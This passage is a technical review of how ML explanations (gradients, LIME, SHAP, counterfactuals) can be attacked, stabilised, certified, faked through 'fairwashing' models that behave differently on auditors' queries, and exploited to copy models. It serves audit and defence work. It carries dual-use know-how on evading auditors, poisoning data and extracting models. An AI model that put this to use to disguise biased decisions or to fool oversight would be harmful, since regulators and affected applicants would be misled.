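‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λmax| × d(p, q) ≤ βC × d(p, q)

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the features. The distance d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface of equal output, which can be much longer than the straight line between them. For the two applicants, d(p, q) is 0.02 and the straight-line distance is 0.014. λmax is the sharpest curvature of the surface in the region, measured as the angle, in radians, through which the surface turns per unit of distance.

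The last expression applies to networks built from softplus units, which are ReLUs with a rounded corner. β sets how sharp the corner is, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem also requires that the gradient stays bounded away from zero in the region and that the surface there is connected. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the bound goes to infinity, so it no longer limits the attacker. This doesn't prove that an attack exists, but the experiments show that one does.

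The bound applies to input changes that don't change the output. Ghorbani and colleagues compared these with input changes that do, and found that the direction that changes an explanation fastest can be perpendicular to the direction that changes the score fastest. Defending a decision against changes in the second direction may therefore do little to stabilize its explanation.

Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that explanations get easier to attack as the number of inputs grows. Their simplest example passes a weighted sum of d inputs through a curved function. If the weights are equal in size and their vector has length 1, changing every input by ε in the worst direction moves the sum by ε√d. This is 10ε for 100 inputs and about 388ε for a photograph with 150,528 values. However, this change multiplies every attribution by the same factor, so the ranking of the features stays the same,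 and the rescaling they use would remove the difference. More inputs strengthen an attack on the explanation only if the gradient can also change direction, as it does at the corner of the higher-rating rule.

### How far an explanation can move

In their July 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey summarise these results as showing that a small perturbation can change the attributions by at least C, "where C can be made arbitrarily large". They do not prove this themselves but refer to the constructions in the two papers.

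The statement is wrong for the higher-rating rule, whose gradient can change by at most √2 (about 1.41), and for any fixed ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues show, as a step in their proof, that the gradient of a softplus network is never longer than the product of the norms of its weight matrices. The same reasoning works for ReLUs, so two gradients of a ReLU network can differ by at most twice that product. If the gradients are rescaled to length 1, they can differ by at most 2.

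The Lipschitz ratio, which was 100 for the two applicants, can grow without limit. The gradient can also change by a larger amount in a different network. If the lender multiplies every score by 1,000, the gradient can change by 1,414, but readers would learn nothing different from the explanation.

For some inputs, a small perturbation cannot change the explanation. An applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.50 is about 0.35 from the corner where the gradient changes, so any shorter move leaves her gradient the same. But Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce almost any pattern in the heat map for a real photograph, and this result probably matters most to someone who reads the heat map.

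### Smoothing the function

If sharp corners are the problem, one remedy is to round them off. The higher-rating rule is the same as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Replacing the ReLU with a softplus unit with β = 10 gives

f₁₀ = (1/10) × log(exp(10x₁) + exp(10x₂))

The gradient is now (0.525, 0.475) for the applicant with ratings of (1.00, 0.99) and (0.475, 0.525) for the applicant with ratings of (0.99, 1.00). The gradients are 0.071 apart and the ratings are 0.014 apart, so the ratio falls from 100 to about 5. For this function, no pair of applicants has a ratio above β/2, which is 5.

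The curvature bound is almost exact here. The maximum curvature is about 7.1 and the distance along the contour is 0.0141, so the rescaled gradients can differ by at most 0.100. They differ by 0.0998, a turn of about 6 degrees instead of 90.

However, f₁₀ is a different function from the real rule, and it gives both applicants a score of 1.064 instead of 1.00. If the lender approves scores above 1.05, it would refuse both applicants under the real rule but approve them under f₁₀. The table shows how the result depends on β. Its last column gives the second agency's part of the gradient for an applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.50, whose score under the real rule doesn't change when the second rating changes slightly.

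| β | Score at (1.00, 0.99) | Ratio for the two applicants | Second agency's part at (1.00, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 1.003 | 46 | 0.000 |
| No smoothing | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |

At β = 1 the explanation is very stable, but it gives more than a third of the credit to a rating that had no effect. At β = 100 it is accurate for this applicant but hardly more stable than the original. Someone still has to choose β, and 10 is a reasonable compromise for ratings on this scale.

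Dombrowski and colleagues proposed this remedy for real networks and called it β-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the decision, and a softplus copy with the same weights supplies the explanation. Lowering β brought the explanations of manipulated images back close to the originals. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly, but these attacks reproduced the target map less closely.

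SmoothGrad gave protection similar to that of β-smoothing. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a network with a single layer, averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the β-smoothed gradient. In deeper networks, the maps from the two methods only looked similar. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while β-smoothing needs one.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradients before and after an attack are both correct, because the network does respond differently to the two images. Any repair that leaves the network unchanged therefore has to describe something other than its exact local behaviour, such as its average behaviour over nearby inputs, and the operator should say so.

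### When the decision changes and the explanation does not

Attackers can also do the reverse, changing the decision while keeping the explanation reassuring. This helps them evade anyone who inspects explanations for signs of tampering. For example, if a sticker on a photograph forces a wrong classification, the heat map may highlight the sticker and reveal the attack. Noppel's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), develops attacks that disguise such traces.

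One attack has two stages. The attacker first adds doctored examples to the training data, so that the network learns to give a chosen class whenever a certain pattern appears. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to an image and perturbs the rest of that image until the explanation also looks right. The attack on heart traces by Wang and colleagues altered only the input, not the training data.

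The search that Dombrowski and colleagues used needs little adjustment to change the decision while keeping the explanation. The attacker sets the target t to the original explanation and replaces the second term with one that pulls the output towards the desired class. With a ReLU network and a gradient explanation, the attacker may not need the first term, because the gradient is the same everywhere on a linear piece of the function. Suppose the lender that uses the higher rating approves scores of at least 0.99. If the applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.50 has her first rating lowered to 0.98, the lender refuses her, but the gradient is still (1, 0) because both inputs lie on the same linear piece.

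Tests of explanation stability miss attacks that reverse the decision but leave the explanation nearly unchanged, because the tests compare only inputs with the same decision. Making an explanation more stable can even help the attacker. Under the smoothed rule, an input change of length 0.02 can move the gradient by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, whether or not the decision changes. If a system has a single score and small perturbations are guaranteed to barely move its gradient, the explanation will look much the same after an attacker reverses the decision with a small perturbation. Many image networks have a separate score for each class, and the explanation switches to a different score when the class changes, so the attack is usually harder against them. In either case, an operator who stabilises the explanation still has to defend the decision against attack.

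### Training for stable explanations

β-smoothing explains a function that does not make the decision. A developer can avoid this mismatch by training a network that is smooth to begin with. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, start from a second bound:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ H* × L

Here h is the ordinary gradient and L is the length of any path from x to x′. H* is the largest size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which shows how fast each part of the gradient changes as each input changes. Unlike the earlier bound, this one also holds when the output changes. For f₁₀, H* is 5, so the ratio can't exceed 5.

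They derive three ways to make H* smaller. Weight decay penalises large weights during training, which helps because the bound on the Hessian depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. Training with softplus units helps because their second derivative never exceeds β/4. The third way adds the squared size of the Hessian to the training loss.

Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass through the network for every input pixel, so its size is estimated by multiplying it by random vectors. On average, the squared length of the product equals the squared size of the Hessian. Each random vector needs only two backward passes.

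The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and networks that classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. As noise in the images increased, the explanations changed well before accuracy fell much. All three methods made the explanations more stable, and combining them worked best. The main test used random noise, which can miss the worst case. The bound does cover deliberate attacks, but it multiplies the sizes of all the layers, so it is likely to be far above what an attacker could achieve. This makes it hard to know how much protection the training gives.

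Noppel instead proposes explanation-aware adversarial training, which adds examples that attack the network's explanations to the usual ones that attack its decisions, so the network can learn to resist both. The curvature methods do not aim to stop an attacker from changing the decision. Noppel compares the approach with earlier ways of stabilising explanations and examines whether the protection carries over to target explanations and attack goals not used in training. This matters because a developer can't train against every heat map an attacker might want. Like ordinary adversarial training, the approach offers no proof of robustness.

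### Certified explanations

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) apply the noise-based certificate for decisions to each pixel of an explanation. They first simplify the heat map by marking the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. They then make 100 noisy copies of the photograph and recompute the simplified map for each. They certify a pixel's label if it holds in more than 75% of the noisy copies, allowing for sampling error, and otherwise give the pixel no label.

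For noise with standard deviation 0.15, the certified radius is 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.10. With 99.9% confidence, no perturbation with a straight-line length below 0.10 can change the label of any certified pixel.

The same procedure works on the lender with two ratings, if "important" means that an agency has the larger part of the gradient. For the applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.99, the first agency ranks first in only about 52% of noisy copies, so the procedure gives it no label. For the applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.50, it ranks first in about 99%, and the procedure certifies it as important. The certified distance of 0.10 is correct but conservative, since her true distance from the corner is 0.35.

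The certificate applies only to the label that wins the vote over noisy copies, not to the heat map that the explanation method produces for the original photograph. It doesn't limit how much the attributions change in size or how they rank within the top K%, although repeating the procedure with several values of K recovers some of the ranking. The decision needs a separate certificate.

The certified radius is also small. If a perturbation spreads evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, the guarantee holds only if each value changes by less than about a fifteenth of a step on the 255-step scale. Changing every value by 8 steps, the limit Ghorbani and colleagues used, gives a perturbation of length 12, which is more than 100 times the certified radius.

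Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five networks. They explained each network at its input, pixel by pixel, and at its final layer, which gives a coarser map that they enlarged to the size of the photograph. At the input of ResNet-18, they could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient, integrated gradients or gradient times input. They could certify far more for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network by fixed rules, and for RISE, which hides random parts of the photograph and records how the output responds.

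Certification rates were generally higher at the final layer, but a high rate did not always mean a useful explanation. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation were among the most certifiable methods there because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every photograph. To check whether certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues arranged photographs of four different classes in a two-by-two grid and generated an explanation for one class. The certified pixels from the plain gradient and guided backpropagation fell on the correct photograph no more often than chance. Relevance propagation and RISE gave the best balance of certified pixels and correct location.

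The amount of computation depends on the explanation method. A plain gradient needs one forward and one backward pass, so a certificate needs 100 of each. RISE used 6,000 random masks for each explanation, so a certificate for one photograph needs 600,000 forward passes. Anani and colleagues limited their experiments to 100 photographs because of the computation required, and chose ones that the networks classified with high confidence. The results may be worse for photographs classified with less confidence, where a reader probably needs the explanation most.

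Stricter certificates need even more noisy copies. When Anani and colleagues required agreement in over 95% of copies, every method's certification rate fell to zero. This was inevitable with only 100 copies, because a pixel whose true agreement rate is exactly 95% would still keep its label in all 100 about 0.6% of the time, and the procedure allows an error of only 0.1%. Adding more noise also enlarges the radius without requiring more copies, but most methods then lose certified pixels.

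As with certificates for decisions, the procedure measures the radius from the image the system receives. If an attacker has already altered that image to move the heat map onto a cloud, the procedure may certify the altered heat map.

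## Changing the model so that its explanation looks acceptable

An operator that wants a more flattering explanation can alter the model rather than the inputs. Every applicant or regulator who then asks for an explanation gets a misleading one. Many explanation methods depend on how the model treats off-distribution inputs, so the operator can change the model's behaviour on those inputs without changing any real decision.

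### One set of decisions, two formulas

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores applicants by

s = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and the bank scales income to a similar range. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), immediately reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income. For every real applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals 0, so the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times this amount gives

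s = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax

A man with an income of 1 and tax of 0.4 scores 1.0 under both formulas. Gradient times input attributes 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income under the first formula, but 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to tax under the second. Gender looks negligible under the second formula, although it affects real decisions just as much as under the first.

The formulas give different scores only for people who don't exist, such as a man with an income of 1 who paid no tax. He scores 1.0 under the first and 401 under the second. LIME and SHAP often query the model about such people, because LIME alters figures separately and SHAP usually mixes values from different applicants. Both would therefore report the huge weights on income and tax.

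Anders and colleagues prove a general version for data on a d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space. For any model and any target explanation, there is another model that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose gradient differs from the target, suitably rescaled, by a mean squared error of at most d/D. The data determine the gradient only along the surface, which leaves the other D − d directions free. If photographs with 150,528 values varied in only 1,000 independent ways, the error would be at most about 0.007. The theorem gives no method for finding the second model, but Anders and colleagues obtained close approximations for image networks by ordinary training.

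### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that contain two rules and a detector that chooses between them. A discriminatory rule decides any case that resembles a real record. An innocuous rule decides everything else, including most of the altered copies of records that LIME and SHAP test the model with. The explainer therefore mostly measures the innocuous rule, which decides few or no real cases.

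The experiments used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida (the COMPAS dataset), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. The innocuous rule used a decoy feature instead. For the defendants and communities, this was an invented feature unrelated to race. For the loan applicants, it was an existing feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

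Slack and colleagues built separate models to deceive LIME and SHAP and tested them on the held-out 10% of records. The table shows how often the attack with one decoy moved the protected feature (race or gender) out of first place in the explanation, and how often the doctored model made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

| Data | Protected feature displaced, LIME | Protected feature displaced, SHAP | Same decision, LIME version | Same decision, SHAP version |
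|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

In one LIME explanation, the weight of race went from −0.42 to 0 and the weight of the decoy from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to deceive with two decoys, which displaced race in 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. SHAP values must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features.

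The LIME result is very strong because the doctored models reproduced every discriminatory decision. The SHAP result is weaker because they changed 9% to 25% of decisions. Men made up 69% of the German applicants, so a model that treated everyone as a man would match the gender rule about 69% of the time. The 80% match in the table is not far above that, which suggests that the operator had to give up much of the discrimination it was trying to hide.

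These rules are also so extreme that anyone who counted the decisions by race or gender on real records would notice the pattern without an explainer. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking LIME or SHAP explanation is poor evidence that a model ignores race, but it does not test whether a regulator who also looked at outcomes would miss the discrimination.

The attack depends on how well the detector recognises altered inputs. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the detector misses altered inputs or flags real ones. The attack failed against LIME until the score reached about 0.8, then abruptly succeeded. It began to work against SHAP at about 0.45, but hid race completely only when the detector was very accurate. Attacks built for LIME did not work against SHAP, so an auditor has good reason to run both.

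### Retraining an image network

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, changed the weights of trained networks by training them further, both to classify correctly and to produce the explanations the researchers wanted. One attack moved the highlighted area of the heat map to the border of every photograph. Another used composite pictures containing an elephant and a fire engine, and made the heat map for each object highlight the other.

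The table gives results for the frame attack on Grad-CAM and the swap attack on layer-wise relevance propagation. Accuracy is the share of ImageNet test photographs that the network classified correctly. Heo and colleagues chose the thresholds for counting an explanation as moved or swapped.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after frame attack | Heat maps moved to the frame | Accuracy after swap attack | Elephant heat maps swapped |
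|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 71.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 34.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 71.9% | 0.0% |

Moving the heat map to a useless place was much easier than moving it to a chosen object. Heo and colleagues reported an accuracy loss of around 2 points, although it reached 3.1 points in one test. Two networks with similar accuracy can still make different decisions on the same photograph.

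Heo and colleagues checked whether retraining had changed what the network relied on, in which case the new explanations could be correct. For one attack on DenseNet121, they disrupted parts of the photographs in order of their supposed importance. Disrupting parts in the original heat map's order affected the retrained network almost exactly as it had affected the original network. Using the new heat map's order had less effect than disrupting parts at random. This is good evidence that the network still relied on the original regions and that the new heat map was wrong, though it covers only one case.

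Grad-CAM had passed the test with randomised weights but could still be manipulated, so passing that test doesn't protect a method from a hostile operator. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could change its heat maps convincingly only by lowering top-five accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes) by about 10 points. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the input, so an attacker must change the gradient across a wider region, which is harder to do without affecting the classifications.

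Researchers retrained a network that predicts people's incomes. Its original explanations gave high importance to race and sex. Retraining hid the importance of both in the explanations, and the network was about as accurate as before. A regulator who received only the retrained network would have no earlier explanation to compare with the new one.

### Expensive advice for one applicant, cheap advice for another

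Anyone who can query the model can check that the change suggested by a counterfactual explanation works, which makes these explanations seem harder to fake. But a suggested change can work and still be far larger than necessary. Slack and colleagues studied this problem in a later paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), which concerns models whose suggested changes differ greatly between applicants who differ only slightly.

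Suppose a lender approves loans of up to £9,000, and also loans of £30,000 or more because it secures those on the borrower's house. It refuses everything in between, and its approval score is lowest at £10,000. Two people with identical records ask for £9,900 and £10,100. Many counterfactual searches change the input in whichever direction raises the score. Such a search finds approval for the first person at £9,000, which is £900 less than they requested, and for the second at £30,000, which is £19,900 more. An operator could place low points like this one so that people in one group are usually advised to make the larger change.

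The second person could in fact have been approved by borrowing £1,100 less. In general, the distances from two applicants to their nearest approvals cannot differ by more than the distance between the applicants. Here the distances are £900 and £1,100, and the applicants are £200 apart. If an auditor finds a much larger difference, the search missed a smaller change for one of the applicants, and the auditor can find one by trying the other applicant's advice. This doesn't work if the applicants differ in something neither can change, such as age, because the smaller change may then be impossible.

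### Fairwashing and what an auditor has to assume

Fairwashing means using misleading evidence to make a biased system look fair. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues described the risk in *Fairwashing* (2019), where the evidence is a simple model that supposedly explains a complex one. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), defines the attack as finding a readable model that is fairer than the original by a chosen measure, for a given group of people. The readable model must also agree with the original in a high share of cases, a share called its fidelity.

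Suppose a lender approves 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower approval rate by the higher one, which gives 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, note that rules often require a ratio of at least 0.8. The lender can meet this figure with a readable model that approves 12 of the women the lender refused and otherwise copies its decisions. The model's fidelity is 88%, which seems high. An auditor who measured fidelity separately by gender would find 100% for men and 76% for women, and would have reason to ask why all the errors concerned women.

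An auditor may be able to query the model, which shows how it responds to chosen inputs. The auditor may instead have a dataset supplied by the operator, which shows how often each group received a favourable decision, or the model's weights, which give its exact formula. Each kind of access supports conclusions about real decisions only under certain assumptions.

| Evidence | Premise | Attack that breaks it |
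|---|---|---|
| Query access | The model that answers the auditor also decides real cases | The operator substitutes another model, or explains its decisions with a fairer one |
| Query access | The model treats the auditor's queries as it treats real cases | Slack and colleagues' innocuous rule answers the explainer |
| Query access | The counterfactual search finds the cheapest change | The model steers the search towards expensive advice |
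| Supplied dataset | The records represent everyone the system judges | The operator selects a flattering sample |
| Supplied dataset | The recorded groups and decisions are correct | The operator edits the records |
| Weights | These are the weights in use | The operator submits other weights |
| Weights | An explanation computed from them describes real decisions | The bank adds tax to its formula, or Heo and colleagues retrain the network |

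An auditor can see all of a model's weights and still misinterpret them. For example, an auditor who reads the bank's second formula without knowing that tax is always 0.4 × income could conclude that gender hardly matters.

In their May 2026 survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". By procedural fairness they mean judging people by the same criteria whatever their protected group. Their main proposition is that for any explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model that receive the same explanations.

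The proof constructs a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real cases. This works only if the two sets of inputs differ. If the auditor submits real records, or records the operator cannot tell from real ones, the model has to give the same answers it gives in use. The proof is therefore a good reason to distrust explainers that use unrealistic queries, but it does not rule out auditing through queries in general. Still, a finite number of queries cannot prove that a model is fair to every possible applicant.

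The survey also overstates an earlier result. Its introduction credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no post-hoc method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. They actually showed how to construct misleading models and then proposed a post-hoc method that resists them, and a later section of the survey acknowledges that their work is not a universal impossibility theorem. The survey also describes the study by Lafargue and colleagues as an attack on LIME, although it is about doctored audit samples. Citing another paper, the survey says that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case efficiently. Given the other errors, that claim needs to be checked against the original proof before anyone relies on it. Even if it is correct, worst-case hardness would not prevent auditors from detecting particular attacks.

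### Keeping the explainer close to real cases

Anders and colleagues counter this manipulation by discarding the part of the gradient that points away from the data. The bank's real applicants never vary in the direction (0, 0.4, −1), because that would break the link between income and tax. Removing this direction from the gradient of either formula leaves (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), so the 1,000-fold term disappears and gender again dominates. They report that the corrected explanations were significantly more robust, both in theory and in experiments. With real data, an auditor has to estimate the directions in which cases vary, which requires enough genuine records.

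SHAP's full definition offers a similar protection. It uses the expected score of real applicants who share the features revealed so far, so it never includes someone who earns an income and pays no tax. Two models that give every real applicant the same score must therefore have identical SHAP values. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants, gender is unrelated to income, and the average income is 0. For the man with an income of 1, both formulas give 0.9 to gender and 0.05 each to income and tax.

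Tax gets credit here even though the first formula doesn't use it. Correlated features share credit, so a postcode that closely tracks race could receive almost half of race's credit in a model that uses only race. Popoola and Sheppard warn that such proxies can hide the source of discrimination. The correction protects against models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs, but it can make a protected feature look less important than it is.

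An auditor can also test the model without attributions by changing only the protected feature in a real record. Changing the bank's gender input from −1 to 1 raises the score by 1.8 under both formulas. The altered record describes a plausible applicant, so a detector like the one Slack and colleagues used would probably have trouble recognising it as a test. This check would still miss a model that discriminated through postcode alone.

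### Checking the explanation itself

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP by multiplying their values for each feature. They tested the combined method only on the COMPAS data. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually. In their tests LIME also began to fail at about 0.75, so the main improvement over LIME is that the decline is much less abrupt.

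They used detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone and acknowledge that a fair comparison needs one built for the combination. An attacker who knew about SHLIME would presumably build one. A feature's product is also 0 if either method gives it 0, as LIME did for race in the example above, so deceiving one method may be enough to hide a feature.

Multiplication also loses the direction of an effect. The first loan applicant's SHAP values for savings and debt were (0.6, −0.4), and LIME's weights would be close to the lender's own, (0.6, −0.8). The product is (0.36, 0.32), so her debt appears to count in her favour. Chauhan and colleagues justify multiplication partly by saying that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, as the −0.4 for her debt shows.

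A different approach is to test whether an explanation fits the model's decisions on real cases. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test called AXE. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them differently, such as two lenders' models, one relying on savings and the other on net worth. A discriminatory model and its doctored version also belong to the same Rashomon set, because they agree on nearly all real cases.

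AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the real records closest to the case on those features alone. It then predicts the model's decision on the case from the model's decisions on those neighbours. If an explanation names race and the model decides by race, neighbours of the same race will nearly always have received the same decision. If the explanation names an unrelated decoy instead, the neighbours' decisions will predict the model's decision less well. AXE never submits an altered record, so it is unaffected if the model applies an innocuous rule to altered records.

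Rawal and colleagues recreated Slack and colleagues' attack in ten versions across the same three datasets. For each version, they constructed some explanations that named the protected feature and others that named a decoy. The AXE test scored the correct explanations higher in all ten comparisons, giving them 0.955 to 1.000 and the decoy explanations 0.680 to 0.765. Two older tests measure how much the model's output changes when features are altered. The first alters the features listed as important in an explanation, and it failed in three of the ten comparisons. The second alters those listed as unimportant, and it failed in seven. Both tests failed because they query the model on altered inputs, which leaves them open to the same attack.

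Rawal and colleagues report a 100% success rate based on these ten comparisons, all of which involve models that use a single protected feature and decoys that predict the decision much less well. AXE would work less well if the decoy were a close proxy for the protected feature. If postcode identified race perfectly in the data, an explanation naming postcode would score as well as one naming race, whichever feature the model used.

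### Detecting a doctored audit sample

AXE and the corrected explanations need genuine records, but auditors often get their records from the operator. Lafargue and colleagues studied the case where an operator hands over a sample chosen or altered to raise the disparate impact ratio, and a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset then tests whether the sample is representative.

The authority first measures how far the submitted sample differs from the full data. For most of the tests, it then draws many random samples of the same size and measures how far those differ. If the submitted sample differs more than 95% of the random ones do, the authority rejects it. Some of the seven tests Lafargue and colleagues used compare only the protected attribute and the decision, while others also compare the rest of each record.

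They assumed that the operator knew the seven tests and could generate many candidate samples. The table shows the highest ratio the operator achieved without failing any test, with samples of 10% and 20% of the data.

| Data | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, Adult dataset | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income, second dataset | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
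| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The operator reached the common threshold of 0.8 on three of the seven datasets, even with the larger sample. Two of these started fairly close to the threshold, so the operator needed only small changes. The third, bank account fraud, started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its records have the outcome that the ratio counts. A 10% sample of its 20,000 records contains about 20 such cases, so changing a few of them can change the ratio a lot while barely altering the sample.

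Lafargue and colleagues recommend using larger samples, running several different tests, and not letting the operator choose the records. Running more tests also makes an honest operator more likely to fail one, because each test rejects about 5% of honest samples. If the seven tests were independent, about 30% of honest operators would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but an authority that treats one failure as proof of fraud will accuse some innocent operators.

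An authority that holds the full dataset can also calculate the ratio from it without relying on the sample. The tests then mainly help establish whether the operator misled the auditor. Neither the tests nor this calculation would reveal that the operator had also edited the full dataset. To detect this, the authority would have to compare some records with a source outside the operator's control, such as the decision letters applicants received.

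## The duty to explain and what explanations give away

When an operator explains its decisions honestly, more stable and faithful explanations are more useful to the people affected, but also to anyone who wants to game or copy the system.

### How many queries it takes to copy the loan score

Suppose a competitor knows that the lender uses a formula of the form

s = a × savings + c × debt + b

but does not know a, c or b. The true values are 0.6, −0.8 and 0. The constant b, called the intercept, is the score of an applicant with average savings and average debt.

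If the lender returns only scores, the competitor needs just three queries to find a, b and c. An application with savings and debt of 0 scores 0, which is b. One with savings of 1 and debt of 0 scores 0.6, which is a + b. One with savings of 0 and debt of 1 scores −0.8, which is c + b. The three applications must not lie on a straight line, because the competitor could then predict the third score from the other two.

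If the lender also returns the gradient, one query is enough to recover a, b and c. For the applicant with savings of 1.0 and debt of 0.5, the lender returns a score of 0.2 and a gradient of (0.6, −0.8). The components of the gradient are a and c, and b is 0.2 − (0.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.

Counterfactual explanations are almost as revealing. The two loan applicants' counterfactuals place the decision boundary at a debt of 0.75 for savings of 1.0, and at a debt of 0.15 for savings of 0.2. The line through these points is debt = 0.75 × savings, so by comparing letters the applicants can work out the lender's whole approval rule, though not the scale of its scores. One letter is enough if the lender reports the nearest refusal by straight-line distance. For the first applicant, the move from (1.0, 0.5) to the nearest refusal at (0.88, 0.66) is in exactly the opposite direction to the weights.

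The table extends the count to a linear rule with 21 features and assumes exact answers. In the first row, the competitor finds each boundary point by starting with an approved and a refused application and halving the gap between them ten times.

| What the lender returns | Queries, 2 features | Queries, 21 features | What the competitor recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | about 20 | about 210 | Approximate boundary |
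| Score | 3 | 22 | Whole formula |
| Score and gradient | 1 | 1 | Whole formula |
| Decision and cheapest change | 2 | 21 | Exact boundary |
| Decision and nearest point in a straight line | 1 | 1 | Exact boundary |

### Copying larger models

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this reasoning to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The gradient of such a network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. These jumps make gradient explanations unstable, and they also reveal the model, because the difference between the gradients on the two sides gives the weights of that unit, up to a sign that the attacker works out later. For the higher-rating rule, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the difference is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), the same weights the ReLU applies to the two ratings.

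An attacker can find each jump in the gradient by repeatedly halving the distance between two inputs with different gradients. Under certain conditions on the weights, the number of queries needed for h hidden units grows roughly as h × log h, however many input features the network has. Without gradients, the number of queries grows at least as fast as h times the number of input features.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a common type of image classifier) needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when it received only predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the same type of network took 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. The saving was only about tenfold for two larger networks, and gradients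 helped very little when the attacker used a different type of network to copy one of them.

These results measure how accurate the copy is, not how often it agrees with the original. *SoK*, the 2026 review of privacy attacks, points out that an accurate copy can still disagree with its target on many cases. The review also describes MEGEX, a later attack that started without any real photographs. MEGEX reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million gradient queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. An operator would probably still notice 2.5 million queries.

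An attacker can use counterfactual explanations to copy a model of tabular records with relatively few queries. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) attacked small neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit-card default. They sent each network up to 1,000 records, received a decision and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on both. The copies agreed with the originals on 94%, 93% and 98% of test cases respectively. On the income data, an attacker who knew only the distribution of each feature separately reached 93%, and one who made up records at random reached about 85%.

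Aïvodji and colleagues also report that their attack did better than an ordinary one that used more queries but no counterfactuals. This comparison is weak for two of the datasets. The ordinary attack's copies were 76% accurate on income and 78% on default, about what a model would score by predicting a low income for everyone or no default for anyone. These copies had probably learned very little, and better training might have narrowed the gap. The high agreement of the counterfactual copies doesn't depend on this comparison.

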